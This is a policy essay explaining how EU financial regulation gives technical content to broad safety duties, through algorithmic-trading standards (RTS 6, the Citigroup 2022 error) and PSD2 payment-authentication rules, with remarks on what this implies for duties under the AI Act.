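# How technical safety duties get their content: EU financial rulemaking and the specification of duties for advanced AI

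## How EU law leaves technical duties to be written later

Safety laws usually contain very little technical detail. In the European Union, the Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) pass an act that obliges companies to have "effective" systems, "appropriate" controls or tests that reflect the "state of the art". Officials of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervisory agencies and engineers on standards committees later specify what companies must build, measure and record. The EU has regulated banks and markets in this way for more than twenty years. Its 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, works similarly. In a few lines, it obliges the developers of the most capable AI models to evaluate them and manage their risks, and it leaves the methods to later documents.

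The EU's main law on securities markets requires firms that trade by computer algorithm to have "effective systems and risk controls". An engineer at such a firm can't work out from that phrase which orders the software must refuse, how quickly someone must be able to stop it, or what test it must pass before it goes live.

Paul Craig, a legal scholar at Oxford, gives the usual reasons why legislators leave detail to be written later in *Delegated and Implementing Acts* (2018). They cannot foresee every situation, they lack the time and expertise to settle everything in the first text, and some rules are needed faster than full legislative procedure allows. Craig argues that this detail still matters politically, because secondary rules can involve choices as contentious as anything in the statute. The Council understood this from the Community's early years. It knew that the Commission would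 have to write secondary rules but refused to let it do so unsupervised, so it set up committees of national experts that could send a measure back to the ministers, a practice known as comitology.

### Four levels and three agencies

The financial version of the arrangement dates from 2001. The EU's finance ministers had asked seven "Wise Men" under Alexandre Lamfalussy, a former president of the European Monetary Institute, how to regulate Europe's securities markets better. The *Final Report of the Committee of Wise Men* (Lamfalussy, Herkströter and colleagues, 2001) put most of the blame on the legislative process. An EU law took more than two years on average to pass, and longer in finance. Negotiators had spent twelve years on a directive about company takeovers without a result. Because directives mixed lasting principles with day-to-day rules, every change, "however small or technical",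 needed a full new proposal.

The committee's remedy was to divide the work into four levels:

- At Level 1, Parliament and Council adopt the basic law, which states the duty and settles the political choices.
- At Level 2, the Commission adopts binding detail, under a power given to it in the Level 1 law.
- At Level 3, supervisors issue guidelines, answers to questions and statements on how to apply the rules.
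- At Level 4, the Commission checks that member states comply and can take them to court.

One of the committee's examples was the prospectus, the document a company publishes when it offers securities to investors. Parliament and Council would define a public offer and set the terms on which a prospectus could be used across the EU. Level 2 rules would specify what a prospectus for each type of security had to contain. The committee insisted that Parliament and Council also decide, in each law, how far Level 2 rules could go, and called this a key democratic safeguard.

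*The Lamfalussy Reform in the EU Securities Markets* (De Visscher, Maiscocq and Varone, 2008) found that the first framework directives passed more quickly than before, and that officials removed bottlenecks by working on Levels 1 and 2 in parallel. The study covered only four directives, and later critics have judged the system's speed less favourably.

At first, committees of national supervisors did the work at Level 3 and advised the Commission on Level 2. According to the European Commission's *Regulatory process in financial services*, the EU turned these committees into independent agencies, the European supervisory authorities (ESAs), after the 2008 financial crisis. The European Banking Authority (EBA) covers banks, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) covers securities markets, and the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) covers insurers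 and pension funds. To create what *Directive 2010/78/EU* (2010) calls a "single rule book" for the whole Union, the legislators gave the agencies the new job of drafting technical standards.

### Delegated and implementing acts

Level 2 acts come in two kinds, which the Lisbon Treaty separated in 2009. The difference decides who can stop them.

A delegated act changes or adds to the law itself. Under EUR-Lex's *Article 290* (2016), the treaty provision on these acts, Parliament and Council may let the Commission "supplement or amend certain non-essential elements" of a law. They must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power, and settle the essential elements themselves. Because the Commission is using a power that belongs to the legislators, either of them can revoke it or veto a particular act, Parliament by a majority of all its members and the Council by a qualified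 majority. By late 2020 they had vetoed only fifteen acts between them and had never revoked a power.

Courts also enforce the limit, which can apply even to the choice of a test method. An EU directive required energy labels to reflect what an appliance consumes in use. In a delegated act for vacuum cleaners, the Commission required consumption to be measured with an empty dust container. The manufacturer Dyson objected that people mostly use the machines partly full. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that measurement in conditions of use was an essential element of the directive, and a year later the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's act.

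An implementing act makes sure that everyone applies the law in the same way, without adding to the law. Member states normally apply EU law themselves, but Article 291 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* gives the task to the Commission, or in special cases to the Council, where the Union needs uniform conditions. The member states therefore supervise the Commission through a committee of their representatives, while Parliament has no veto. *The EU Legislative Process Explained* (2024), a guide by the law firm Clifford Chance, describes two forms of this control. In the advisory procedure, the Commission must take "utmost account" of the committee's opinion but may depart from it. In the examination procedure, a negative opinion stops the act unless the Commission revises it or wins on appeal.

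Türk concludes in *Delegated Rulemaking in the European Union Fifteen Years Post-Lisbon* (2024) that there is still no clear line between supplementing a law and implementing it in general terms.

Financial law has a special type of delegated act and a special type of implementing act. A regulatory technical standard (RTS) is a delegated act that an ESA drafts and the Commission adopts. An implementing technical standard (ITS) is an implementing act drafted and adopted in the same way, and mostly contains forms, templates and procedures. For ordinary Level 2 acts, the Commission writes the text itself, often on an ESA's advice.

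### Why an agency's draft needs the Commission

EU case law is an obstacle to letting ESMA adopt its own standards, although that would be simpler and its staff may well know more about trading systems than anyone in the Commission. Under the *Meroni* doctrine, named after a 1958 judgment about private-law bodies that administered a scrap-metal scheme, an EU institution may give a separate body clearly defined executive powers, but not broad discretion to make policy. In *Romano* (1981), the Court went further and denied such bodies the power to adopt general rules with legal force. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the EU* (2014) explains that this case law arose from worries that wide delegation would upset the balance the treaties created between the institutions, and that courts might be unable to review what the agency did.

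The United Kingdom relied on both judgments in its unsuccessful challenge to ESMA's emergency power to restrict short selling, the sale of securities that the seller does not own in the hope that their price will fall. In *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union found the power "precisely delineated" and open to judicial review. ESMA could act only against a threat to markets or financial stability with cross-border effects, and only where national authorities had done nothing or too little. It also had to review its measures at least every three months. The Court also held that the treaties allow agencies to adopt acts of general application, and that power can be delegated in ways other than those set out in Articles 290 and 291. The judgment loosened the doctrine considerably but did not give agencies a general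 power to make rules. For technical standards, the legislators have kept the older and safer division, in which the agency drafts and the Commission adopts.

ESMA's founding law, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) No 1095/2010* (2010), reflects the doctrine. It says that an RTS must be technical and "shall not imply strategic decisions or policy choices". That requirement is hard to meet, because a standard that fixes how severe a test must be, or how large a loss is tolerable, decides how much risk other people will bear. If Craig is right about detail, agencies make policy choices all the time, and the Commission, which has a treaty mandate, becomes answerable for those choices when it signs the standards.

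### One technical standard, from mandate to application

The EU's regulation on markets in financial instruments, in the version on EUR-Lex (2025), contains a typical mandate. It exempts certain central-bank operations from some of its rules and leaves ESMA to draft an RTS on which operations those are. The steps, and their time limits under the ESMA Regulation, are these:

1. The Level 1 law sets the subject and the date. Here ESMA had to submit its draft by 29 March 2026.
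2. Before that date, ESMA holds an open public consultation, analyses costs and benefits, and asks its stakeholder group for advice. There is no fixed period; the public must have "reasonable time" to respond. ESMA has to publish a summary of the comments and an overview of how it used them. It may skip the consultation and the analysis only where they would be highly disproportionate to the standard's impact or urgency.
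3. ESMA sends the draft to the Commission, with copies to Parliament and Council. If it misses the date, the Commission may set a new one, and only if ESMA misses that as well may the Commission write the standard without it.
4. The Commission has three months to decide. For a draft that arrives on the last permitted day, that means 29 June 2026. If it wants changes, it returns the draft with reasons and ESMA has six weeks to submit an amended text. After those six weeks the Commission may adopt the standard with its own amendments, or reject it.
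5. Once the Commission has adopted the standard and notified them, Parliament and Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. In the example that takes the process to 29 September or 29 December 2026. One objection is enough to keep the standard from entering into force. If both declare early that they will not object, it need not wait.
6. The EU publishes the standard in its Official Journal. It enters into force on the date that the text gives, normally twenty days later, though firms may get longer to prepare before they have to apply it.

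A draft that nobody disputes can take nine months from submission to the end of the veto period, on top of the time ESMA spent writing it. The limits on the Commission are also weak. If it cannot decide within three months, it only has to inform Parliament and the Council. Once ESMA's six weeks are over, the Regulation sets no further deadline for the Commission.

An ITS follows the same path with two differences. The Commission can give itself a fourth month, and there is no veto period afterwards.

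A Level 1 duty may already apply while its Level 2 rules are still being written. To deal with this, legislators gave the ESAs an instrument in 2019 called a "no action letter". Where missing Level 2 rules leave real doubt about what a law requires, ESMA must write to the Commission and the national supervisors, propose a remedy and say how urgent it is. Where necessary, it also issues an opinion on particular provisions to keep supervisors consistent until the rules arrive. The letter's name is somewhat misleading, because ESMA has no power to suspend the duty.

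### Guidelines: comply or explain

An ESA can write a technical standard only where a Level 1 law mandates it, but it has a general power to issue guidelines. Guidelines are the quickest way to fill a gap because they don't need the Commission's approval and can't be vetoed.

Guidelines are not legally binding, but supervisors and firms must "make every effort" to comply with them. Within two months of a guideline being issued, each national supervisor must confirm that it complies or intends to, or give the ESA its reasons for not doing so. The ESA publishes the names of those that refuse. Lawyers call this "comply or explain". The duty to explain applies to the supervisor, and a firm has to report only if the guideline requires it. But a firm whose own supervisor has accepted a guideline takes a risk if it treats it as optional.

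Published questions and answers rank below guidelines. Anyone may ask an ESA how a rule works in practice, but the answer is not binding. If the question requires interpreting EU law, the ESA must pass it to the Commission, though only the Court of Justice can settle it definitively.

### The product-safety route

Türk observes that the Lisbon Treaty covers only part of the rulemaking in the EU, and that private parties write rules largely outside the Treaty's framework. The biggest example is product safety, where since 1985 the EU has left the technical detail of many laws to private standards bodies.

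Here too the law starts with a general duty, called an essential requirement. EU toy law, for example, requires that toys for children under three, and their detachable parts, be too large to swallow or inhale. The Commission then asks one or more of the three European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a standard that supports the requirement. Most members of their technical committees are experts sent by national standards bodies, and many work for the companies that make the products. For toys, the committee turned the requirement into a test that uses a small cylinder of fixed dimensions. A toy fails if a part fits entirely inside the cylinder in any position.

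When the committee has finished and the national bodies have voted in favour, the Commission checks the text against its request and cites it in the Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a manufacturer who follows the harmonised standard meets the legal requirements it covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. A manufacturer may use another method but must then show that it satisfies the law, and most find the standard cheaper. If a standard is missing or inadequate, some laws let the Commission set its own technical requirements, called common specifications, through an implementing act.

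A regulatory technical standard (RTS) binds every firm within its scope. A harmonised standard instead affects who has to prove compliance, although the Court of Justice has held that such standards form part of EU law. Parliament can veto an RTS, but it can only lodge an objection to a harmonised standard and wait for the Commission to decide.

| Instrument | Who drafts | Who adopts | Who can block | Legal force |
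|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 law | Commission | Parliament and Council | Parliament or Council | Binding |
| Delegated act | Commission | Commission | Parliament or Council | Binding |
| RTS | ESA | Commission | Parliament or Council | Binding |
| Implementing act | Commission | Commission | Committee of member states, in the examination procedure | Binding |
| ITS | ESA | Commission | No veto for Parliament or Council | Binding |
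| Guidelines | ESA | ESA | Nobody; a national supervisor may decline, with reasons | Comply or explain |
| Harmonised standard | Private standards body | The same body; Commission cites it | Commission, by refusing to cite it | Voluntary; gives a presumption of conformity |

### The AI Act's two tracks

The AI Act borrows mainly from product safety. Its first track covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants or banks use to judge whether a person can repay a loan. The Act sets essential requirements for these systems, including risk management, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy, and JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the harmonised standards. The second track covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many different tasks, and is strictest for those "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that any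 model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this category. Providers of models with systemic risk must carry out model evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Until a harmonised standard exists, they can show that they meet this and their other duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, drawn up under the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises them. The Act does not define "model evaluation", but in practice the term means systematically testing a trained model to find out what it can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards hold. Methods range from sets of exam-like questions to simulated tasks and deliberate attempts by experts to make the model behave harmfully.

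## Algorithmic trading: from "effective risk controls" to tests and kill switches

On 6 May 2010 the main US share indices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. US regulators traced the start of this "flash crash" to a fund whose software sold a huge number of futures contracts without regard to price. In late July 2012 the US broker Knight Capital installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers and forgot the eighth. On 1 August, obsolete code on that server began sending unintended orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The European Commission proposed new rules on algorithmic trading between the two events, and Parliament and Council were still negotiating them at the time of Knight's loss.

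Those negotiations produced Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's 2014 directive on securities markets. Its first paragraph requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have "effective systems and risk controls suitable to the business it operates". The firm needs systems that can cope with faults and heavy traffic, stay within "appropriate trading thresholds and limits", and don't send erroneous orders or contribute to a disorderly market. It must also ensure that the systems are "fully tested and properly monitored".

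Even if this paragraph had existed in 2012, an engineer at Knight could have read it before the installation and still missed the eighth server. The directive left the detail to a regulatory technical standard, which ESMA had to draft by 3 July 2015.

### What RTS 6 requires

The standard is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016). It later received the number 2017/589, and practitioners call it RTS 6. Its duties cover an algorithm from development to daily use.

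Before releasing or substantially updating a trading algorithm, a firm must have a clearly defined method for developing and testing it, and a person designated by senior management must authorise the release or update. The method has to ensure that the algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner", that it keeps working in stressed markets, and that the firm can switch it off where necessary. The firm must run these tests separately from its live trading systems and record every material change to the software, including who made it and who approved it. Algorithms that only produce decisions for a person to carry out by hand are exempt from the testing rules.

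Conformance testing is narrower. It checks that the firm's system works properly with the trading venue's matching logic (the software that pairs buy and sell orders) and correctly processes the venue's data. A firm must run these tests when it first gains access to a venue, when the venue materially changes its systems, and before the firm deploys or materially updates its own system.

Before release, the firm must set limits on how many financial instruments the algorithm may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it may build up and how many venues it may use. RTS 6 contains no figures for these limits. A recital says only that they should be "cautious".

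Once the algorithm is running, its orders must pass several controls before they reach the market:

- Price collars block or cancel orders outside a set price range.
- Maximum values and volumes stop "uncommonly large" orders.
- Message limits cap how many orders, changes and cancellations the firm sends.
- Execution throttles count how often a strategy has repeated itself. After a preset number of repetitions the system shuts off until a designated employee turns it on again.

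A working throttle would probably have stopped Knight's old code, which kept sending orders because it no longer kept count of those already filled.

Staff must also monitor all algorithmic trading in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds of the event. For emergencies, RTS 6 requires a "kill functionality" that lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues it is connected to. The firm must therefore know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.

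Every year the firm assesses its algorithms, governance, continuity plans and overall compliance with Article 17. Its risk managers write a validation report, its internal auditors (if it has any) audit the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies. National supervisors may ask for details of the controls and tests, but RTS 6 does not require them to approve the report.

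As part of the yearly assessment, the firm tests whether its systems can cope with twice the highest number of messages it sent and received, and twice its highest trading volume, during the previous six months. The recitals give no reason for choosing two as the multiple. The text also doesn't specify whether the peak is that of a day, a minute or a second. If a firm's busiest day brought 40 million messages, a system that handles 80 million spread over a day may still fail in a sudden burst. The test also becomes easier after a quiet half-year, since the firm's own recent history sets the load.

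An inspector can verify several of these duties from a log or a demonstration: the doubled load, the five-second alert, the yearly report, the separate test environment, the record of changes, and the ability to cancel every open order. Others require someone to judge what behaviour was "unintended", what size is "uncommonly large", and how deep a review a proposed change deserves. RTS 6 sets numbers for volume, speed and frequency, but leaves each firm to choose the thresholds that determine how much damage a faulty algorithm can do. This is reasonable, because an order size that is routine in government bonds would be far too large in the shares of a small company. But a firm can then have the maximum order value that RTS 6 requires and still set it too high to be of any use.

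### Why firms had until 2018

ESMA consulted the public on its draft from 19 December 2014 to 2 March 2015. Its stakeholder group declined to give an opinion because the standards were so technical. The draft reached the Commission on 28 September 2015, twelve weeks late. The Commission took almost ten months instead of three and adopted the standard on 19 July 2016. The published version (European Commission, 2017) dates from 31 March 2017.

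By then the original starting date of MiFID II, 3 January 2017, had already passed. The legislators had foreseen difficulties and allowed thirty months between adoption and application, instead of the usual eighteen to twenty-four. But on 2 October 2015, four days after sending the draft of RTS 6, ESMA told the Commission that a delay was unavoidable.

The official reason, given in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), was that essential data systems would not be ready. ESMA and the national supervisors had to build a database of every financial instrument under the new law, with feeds from around 300 trading venues. EUbusiness reported that it would cover about 15 million instruments. The late standards contributed to the problem. The Commission divided the work on the database into five steps, and the first, "business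 requirements", consisted of the technical standards, so programmers had no final specification to build to until the standards were settled. ESMA expected to finish by January 2018, provided that the relevant standards were settled by June 2016.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/1034* (2016) accordingly moved the start of the whole law to 3 January 2018. The Commission had considered postponing only the parts that needed the data, but rejected this because firms would have had to build their systems in stages, at greater cost, and because someone would have had to decide which rules could start on time. Some of the algorithmic trading rules, such as those on minimum price steps, did depend on the database. A firm can cancel its own orders without an EU database, but the kill function requirement was still delayed by a year with the rest. It took effect more than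 three and a half years after the legislators adopted the original directive.

### The Citigroup order of 2 May 2022

The most instructive failure since then happened in London. *MiFID RTS 6*, from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), confirms that the UK kept its own version of the standard after leaving the EU. The FCA, which supervises conduct in UK markets, later reconstructed the morning of the failure almost minute by minute.

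According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. At 08:54 the trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollar value. This created 349 orders worth $444 billion. The trader then checked only one figure on the screen. Because a data feed was down, the software calculated that figure by multiplying the number of units by a default price of minus one. It displayed minus 58 million, the number the trader expected.

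At 08:56 a pop-up box appeared with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. Some came from hard blocks, which a trader cannot override and which stopped $248 billion of the basket. Most came from soft blocks, which the trader overrode all at once without reading the whole list. A last box showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Other controls blocked or suspended much of the rest. The trader noticed a problem at 09:07, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares on exchanges in thirteen countries, 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares outside the UK had briefly fallen to just over 4% below its previous close, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

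The firm had most of the kinds of control that RTS 6 lists, and several of them worked. But its hard limit for a single share order was $2 billion, which it cut to $250 million three days after the error. It had no hard limit on the value of a whole basket, although its New York desk had used one since 2013. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold for this control from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since.

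The monitoring is perhaps more troubling. Within about six seconds, the software produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team on duty, covering for colleagues on leave, did not escalate them. While prices fell, its members called trading desks and checked newswires to find out what was happening to the market. A second team's system filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and that team sent an email twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. RTS 6 requires alerts within five seconds, but it requires people to act on them only "as soon as possible".

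The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the UK's banks and large investment firms, records that Citigroup had tested its trading systems individually but had never tested an order's path through all of them. In August 2020 an internal audit warned that nobody was monitoring how traders overrode soft blocks in the same system used in 2022. In May 2021 a software bug disabled both a check for duplicate orders and the alerts that should have revealed the fault. The firm generated more than a million orders in one share before the exchange noticed something odd and staff stopped the orders. Four months later, auditors found that testing teams could not show they had adequately carried out the yearly tests of trading controls. Supervisors had criticised the firm's controls in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Citigroup was repairing many of these faults and had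 fixed most of those its auditors and compliance staff identified, but the review process evidently found weaknesses more reliably than it got the important ones fixed in time.

In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling. It was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA. Both supervisors relied on their general principles for firms and on UK rules that repeat the broad wording of Article 17(1). Neither based its fine on a number in RTS 6, and it's hard to see which number they could have used. Citigroup had a maximum order value, and RTS 6 doesn't specify what that value should be. The supervisors needed the vague word "effective" to punish Citigroup for setting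 the limit far too high.

This case suggests that RTS 6 is better at getting firms to install controls than at making them choose sensible settings. A single case can't show whether the standard works, though, because the bad orders that controls stop every day never become public.

### ESMA's later guidance, and AI

ESMA's 2021 review of the regime found no fundamental problem. But the 2022 error also hit the Nordic exchanges, and in 2024 ESMA and the national supervisors examined how firms across the EU used pre-trade controls. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had built these controls into their trading and risk management, but that practices were "often divergent and not always robust".

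The briefing answers some basic questions that the law left open. It defines an algorithm and an algorithmic trading strategy. The second definition matters because firms must test each strategy but had been free to decide what counted as one, so a firm could treat its trading in many instruments and venues as a single strategy or claim to have thousands. The briefing also specifies that a trader must not be able to override a hard block or get around it by slicing a large order into small ones. Firms should apply their limits to the original order as well as to the slices, and record how often each control is triggered. They still choose the limits themselves, but should document their reasons with quantitative data.

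Even the stress test requires some judgement. ESMA considers a doubled message load fairly simple to test. A doubled trading volume is harder to test because the test must cover everything from an order's creation to its post-trade processing, and here ESMA accepts a "reasonable level of assurance".

The briefing isn't binding, and supervisors can ignore it without explaining why, which they couldn't do with ESMA's guidelines. It may still influence firms. The law firm Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* already advises clients to assess themselves against RTS 6 article by article, as the briefing recommends, and to deal specifically with any AI they use.

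Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI, and the AI Act does not currently class AI trading systems as high-risk. ESMA therefore applies the existing duties to AI. It says supervisors should check whether a firm's yearly assessment takes its use of AI into account. It considers it good practice to test again after certain changes, including retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small recalibrations, none of which seems to need a test, can add up to an untested material change.

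RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have "at least a general understanding" of how the firm's algorithms operate. ESMA concludes from this that the algorithms should be explainable, and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. This reads a lot into a provision about what compliance staff should know, and the briefing offers no test of whether an explanation is good enough. The limits on orders are easier to apply to AI. An order has a price and a quantity, so a price collar can block a badly priced order whether a simple formula or a neural network produced it. ESMA adds that firms should still consider the risks of AI-generated trading signals when they set those limits, because such signals often lead to orders without human intervention.

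## Payment security: a rule that relaxes when measured fraud is low

RTS 6 lets trading firms choose the limits that determine how much an error can cost, whereas the EU's payment security rules set a numerical threshold for the harm itself. A payment provider may skip a security check on smaller online payments while its fraud rate is at or below a published percentage, but it loses this exemption if the rate stays above it.

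The check, called strong customer authentication, requires the customer to give at least two of three independent proofs of identity: something only the customer knows (a password), something only the customer has (a phone or card) and something the customer is (a fingerprint). A stolen password alone is therefore not enough to make a payment.

Article 97 of *Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), known as PSD2, requires banks and other payment providers to authenticate customers in this way when they access their payment accounts online, start an electronic payment, or do anything else remotely that may carry a risk of fraud. For remote payments, such as online purchases, the provider must also link the authentication to a specific amount and payee.

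Article 98 left most of the rest to a regulatory technical standard, which the EBA had to draft with the European Central Bank (ECB) by 13 January 2017. The standard had to specify how authentication works, when providers may skip it, how they protect passwords and codes, and how banks' systems communicate with those of other firms. The legislators wanted it to ensure security and fair competition and to allow "user-friendly, accessible and innovative means of payment". These aims conflict because extra checks stop some thieves but also make some honest customers abandon purchases. The EBA had to decide how much fraud to tolerate for convenience, which is hard to call a purely technical question.

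### The EBA and the Commission disagree

The EBA consulted on a first draft in August 2016 and received 224 responses. That draft had no exemption for payments that a provider judged low-risk. The EBA added one, tied to fraud rates, in the final draft it published on 23 February 2017, almost six weeks after the deadline. It also raised the limit for exempt small online payments from €10 to €30.

In May 2017 the Commission told the EBA that it intended to make four changes: independent audits of providers that used the new exemption, a further exemption for secure corporate payment systems, direct reporting of fraud figures to the EBA, and a fallback for firms that depend on access to banks' systems. On 29 June the EBA published an opinion (EBA, 2017) that supported the aims but disagreed with three of the four changes and set out its own amended text.

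The Commission adopted the standard on 27 November 2017 as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018). The final text includes some version of each of the Commission's four changes, though the EBA sees a provider's fraud figures only if it asks for them.

### Screen scraping

The argument about the fallback concerned start-ups that compete with banks. Some let a customer pay a shop straight from a bank account instead of by card. Others show a person's accounts at several banks in one app. For years many relied on screen scraping, in which the customer gave the start-up their online banking username and password, and its software logged in as the customer and read or filled in the web pages. PSD2 gave these firms the right to access payment accounts with the customer's consent, but left the technical means to the standard.

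Banks wanted screen scraping to end. They argued that it taught customers to hand over their passwords, that a bank couldn't tell a legitimate start-up from a thief, and that the software had access to far more data than it needed, such as savings and loans. They preferred a dedicated interface, a separate connection through which a start-up identifies itself and receives only the data it is entitled to.

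The start-ups replied that banks would then build and run the only interface their competitors could use. If it was slow or often broken, a start-up's service would fail while the bank's own app kept working. Screen scraping, by contrast, needed no cooperation from the bank.

The EBA's February draft banned access without identification and required a dedicated interface to perform as well as the bank's own online service. The Commission doubted this was enough and wanted start-ups to be able to use the customer's login page when the interface failed. The EBA objected that banks would have to pay for two routes, that this could discourage them from developing good interfaces, and that a fault in one route might well affect the other.

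The final text gives each side part of what it wanted. A bank may offer a dedicated interface or let start-ups use its customer website, but start-ups must identify themselves either way. If the bank offers a dedicated interface, it must publish quarterly statistics on the performance of that interface and of its own online service. It must not create "obstacles", such as extra registrations. A breakdown may be presumed when five requests in a row go unanswered for 30 seconds. Start-ups may then use the customer website until the bank restores the interface, but they must log the data they access and justify using the website if their supervisor asks.

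A bank's supervisor, after consulting the EBA, must exempt the bank from providing this fallback if the interface meets the performance rules, if start-ups are satisfied with its design and testing and have used it widely for at least three months, and if the bank fixes problems without undue delay. The supervisor must revoke the exemption if the bank fails to meet the performance rules and fix problems for more than two consecutive weeks. The bank then has up to two months to build the fallback, so a start-up that has already had poor access for two weeks may wait another two months for an alternative.

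These provisions didn't settle every dispute. The questions collected under the EBA's *Article 98* include one from 2024 about revoking a bank's exemption after a prolonged disruption, and one from 2025 about whether a bank creates an obstacle by making customers select their client segment on an extra screen.

### How the fraud-rate exemption works

Much of the standard is precise. An authentication code works only once, a provider must block access after no more than five failed attempts in a row, and an online banking session must end after five minutes without activity. Changing the amount or the payee invalidates the code for a remote payment, so a thief who intercepts the code for a €40 payment to a bookshop can't use it to send €4,000 somewhere else. Other parts are as open as anything in MiFID II. Fingerprint readers and similar devices must have a "very low probability" of accepting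 the wrong person, but the standard gives no figure.

Most of the exemptions depend on the type of payment. Providers may skip authentication for contactless payments of up to €50 and remote payments of up to €30, as long as the running total or number of these payments stays within set limits. They may also skip it for transport fares and parking fees at unattended machines, payments to payees on a list the customer has approved, repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, and transfers between a customer's own accounts at one provider.

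The exemption for low-risk payments in Article 18 also depends on the provider's fraud record. The provider calculates its fraud rate by dividing the value of its fraudulent remote payments over 90 days by the value of all its remote payments of the same type. It must count fraud even if it later recovers the money. The annex sets the highest fraud rate at which the provider may skip authentication for payments up to a given size. The last column of this table applies the card rates to a provider that handles €2 billion of remote card payments in 90 days.

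| Payments up to | Maximum card fraud rate | Maximum credit-transfer fraud rate | Card fraud allowed on €2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% | €2.6 million |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% | €1.2 million |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% | €200,000 |

If this provider has €1 million of card fraud, its fraud rate is 0.05%, so it may skip authentication for card payments up to €250. It would have to reduce fraud by four fifths to raise that limit to €500.

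A provider with a low fraud rate must also score the risk of each payment in real time. It may not use the exemption if it detects, for example, unusual spending, malware or an abnormal location. An auditor must check its method and fraud rates every year, and the auditor must be external in the first year and at least every three years after that. According to the EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), a provider that skips authentication is also liable for any unauthorised payment that results, which gives it a financial reason to be careful even when its rate is well below the limit.

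Suppose fraud rises to €1.5 million on the same €2 billion. The rate is now 0.075%, above the 0.06% limit for the €250 band. The provider must immediately tell its supervisor and describe how it will bring the rate down. If the rate stays above 0.06% for two consecutive quarters, the provider must go back to authenticating payments between €100 and €250. It can still skip authentication for payments up to €100, because its rate is below the 0.13% limit for that band. It can use the higher band again after one quarter at or below 0.06%, but must first send the supervisor evidence of the lower rate.

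The two-quarter rule is slightly hard to reconcile with Article 18, under which any payment counts as low-risk only if the fraud rate is within the limit. Read alone, Article 18 would end the exemption after one quarter above the limit.

A more important weakness is that the formula averages fraud over authenticated and exempt payments. Suppose the provider authenticates €1.6 billion of its payments and loses 0.02% of that to fraud, or €320,000. It exempts the other €400 million and loses 0.17%, or €680,000. Its total is again €1 million and its official rate 0.05%, so it qualifies for the €250 band, although the fraud rate on its exempt payments is higher than even the €100 band allows. Providers must record fraud separately for each exemption, so a supervisor could ask for these figures, but the separate rate has no automatic consequence.

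Even so, a supervisor can apply this rule without deciding what "effective" security means. The provider can choose its own fraud-detection software, and nobody has to rewrite the standard when the software changes. The rule works because fraud is frequent and someone usually notices missing money. A similar rule for AI developers would work only if the harm it measured were also frequent and usually noticed.

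### Are the exemptions in the directive?

In *Tackling the Twin Paradox of EU Financial Regulation*, a policy brief published by the Brussels think tank CEPS, Arnal (2025) argues that EU law often puts too much technical detail into Level 1, where it is slow to change. Arnal uses PSD2 as an example, describing strong authentication and "a detailed list of exemptions" as "enshrined in the directive", so that Parliament and Council would have to reopen the law even to set a new threshold.

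The brief is right about the basic duty but wrong about the exemptions. Article 98 of the directive requires the EBA to specify the exemptions and gives only the criteria it must use: the level of risk, the amount or recurrence of the payment, and the payment channel. The delegated regulation contains the list of exemptions, the amounts in euros and the fraud rates.

In 2022 the Commission changed an exemption without amending the directive. It revised the standard so that customers who only look at their balance or recent payments need to authenticate every 180 days instead of every 90. The revision also generally stopped banks from asking for authentication more often when customers view this information through a start-up's app.

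The EBA had to review the rule's fraud rates by March 2021, but the current figures are the same as those in the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017). Setting a number at Level 2 makes it easier to change but doesn't ensure that anyone will change it.

### The missed start date

PSD2 began to apply in January 2018, but the legislators had tied the authentication duty to the technical standard, so the duty began to apply only 18 months after the standard entered into force. Providers therefore never had to comply with a duty whose content was still unknown. However, the months of argument between the EBA and the Commission also delayed the protection.

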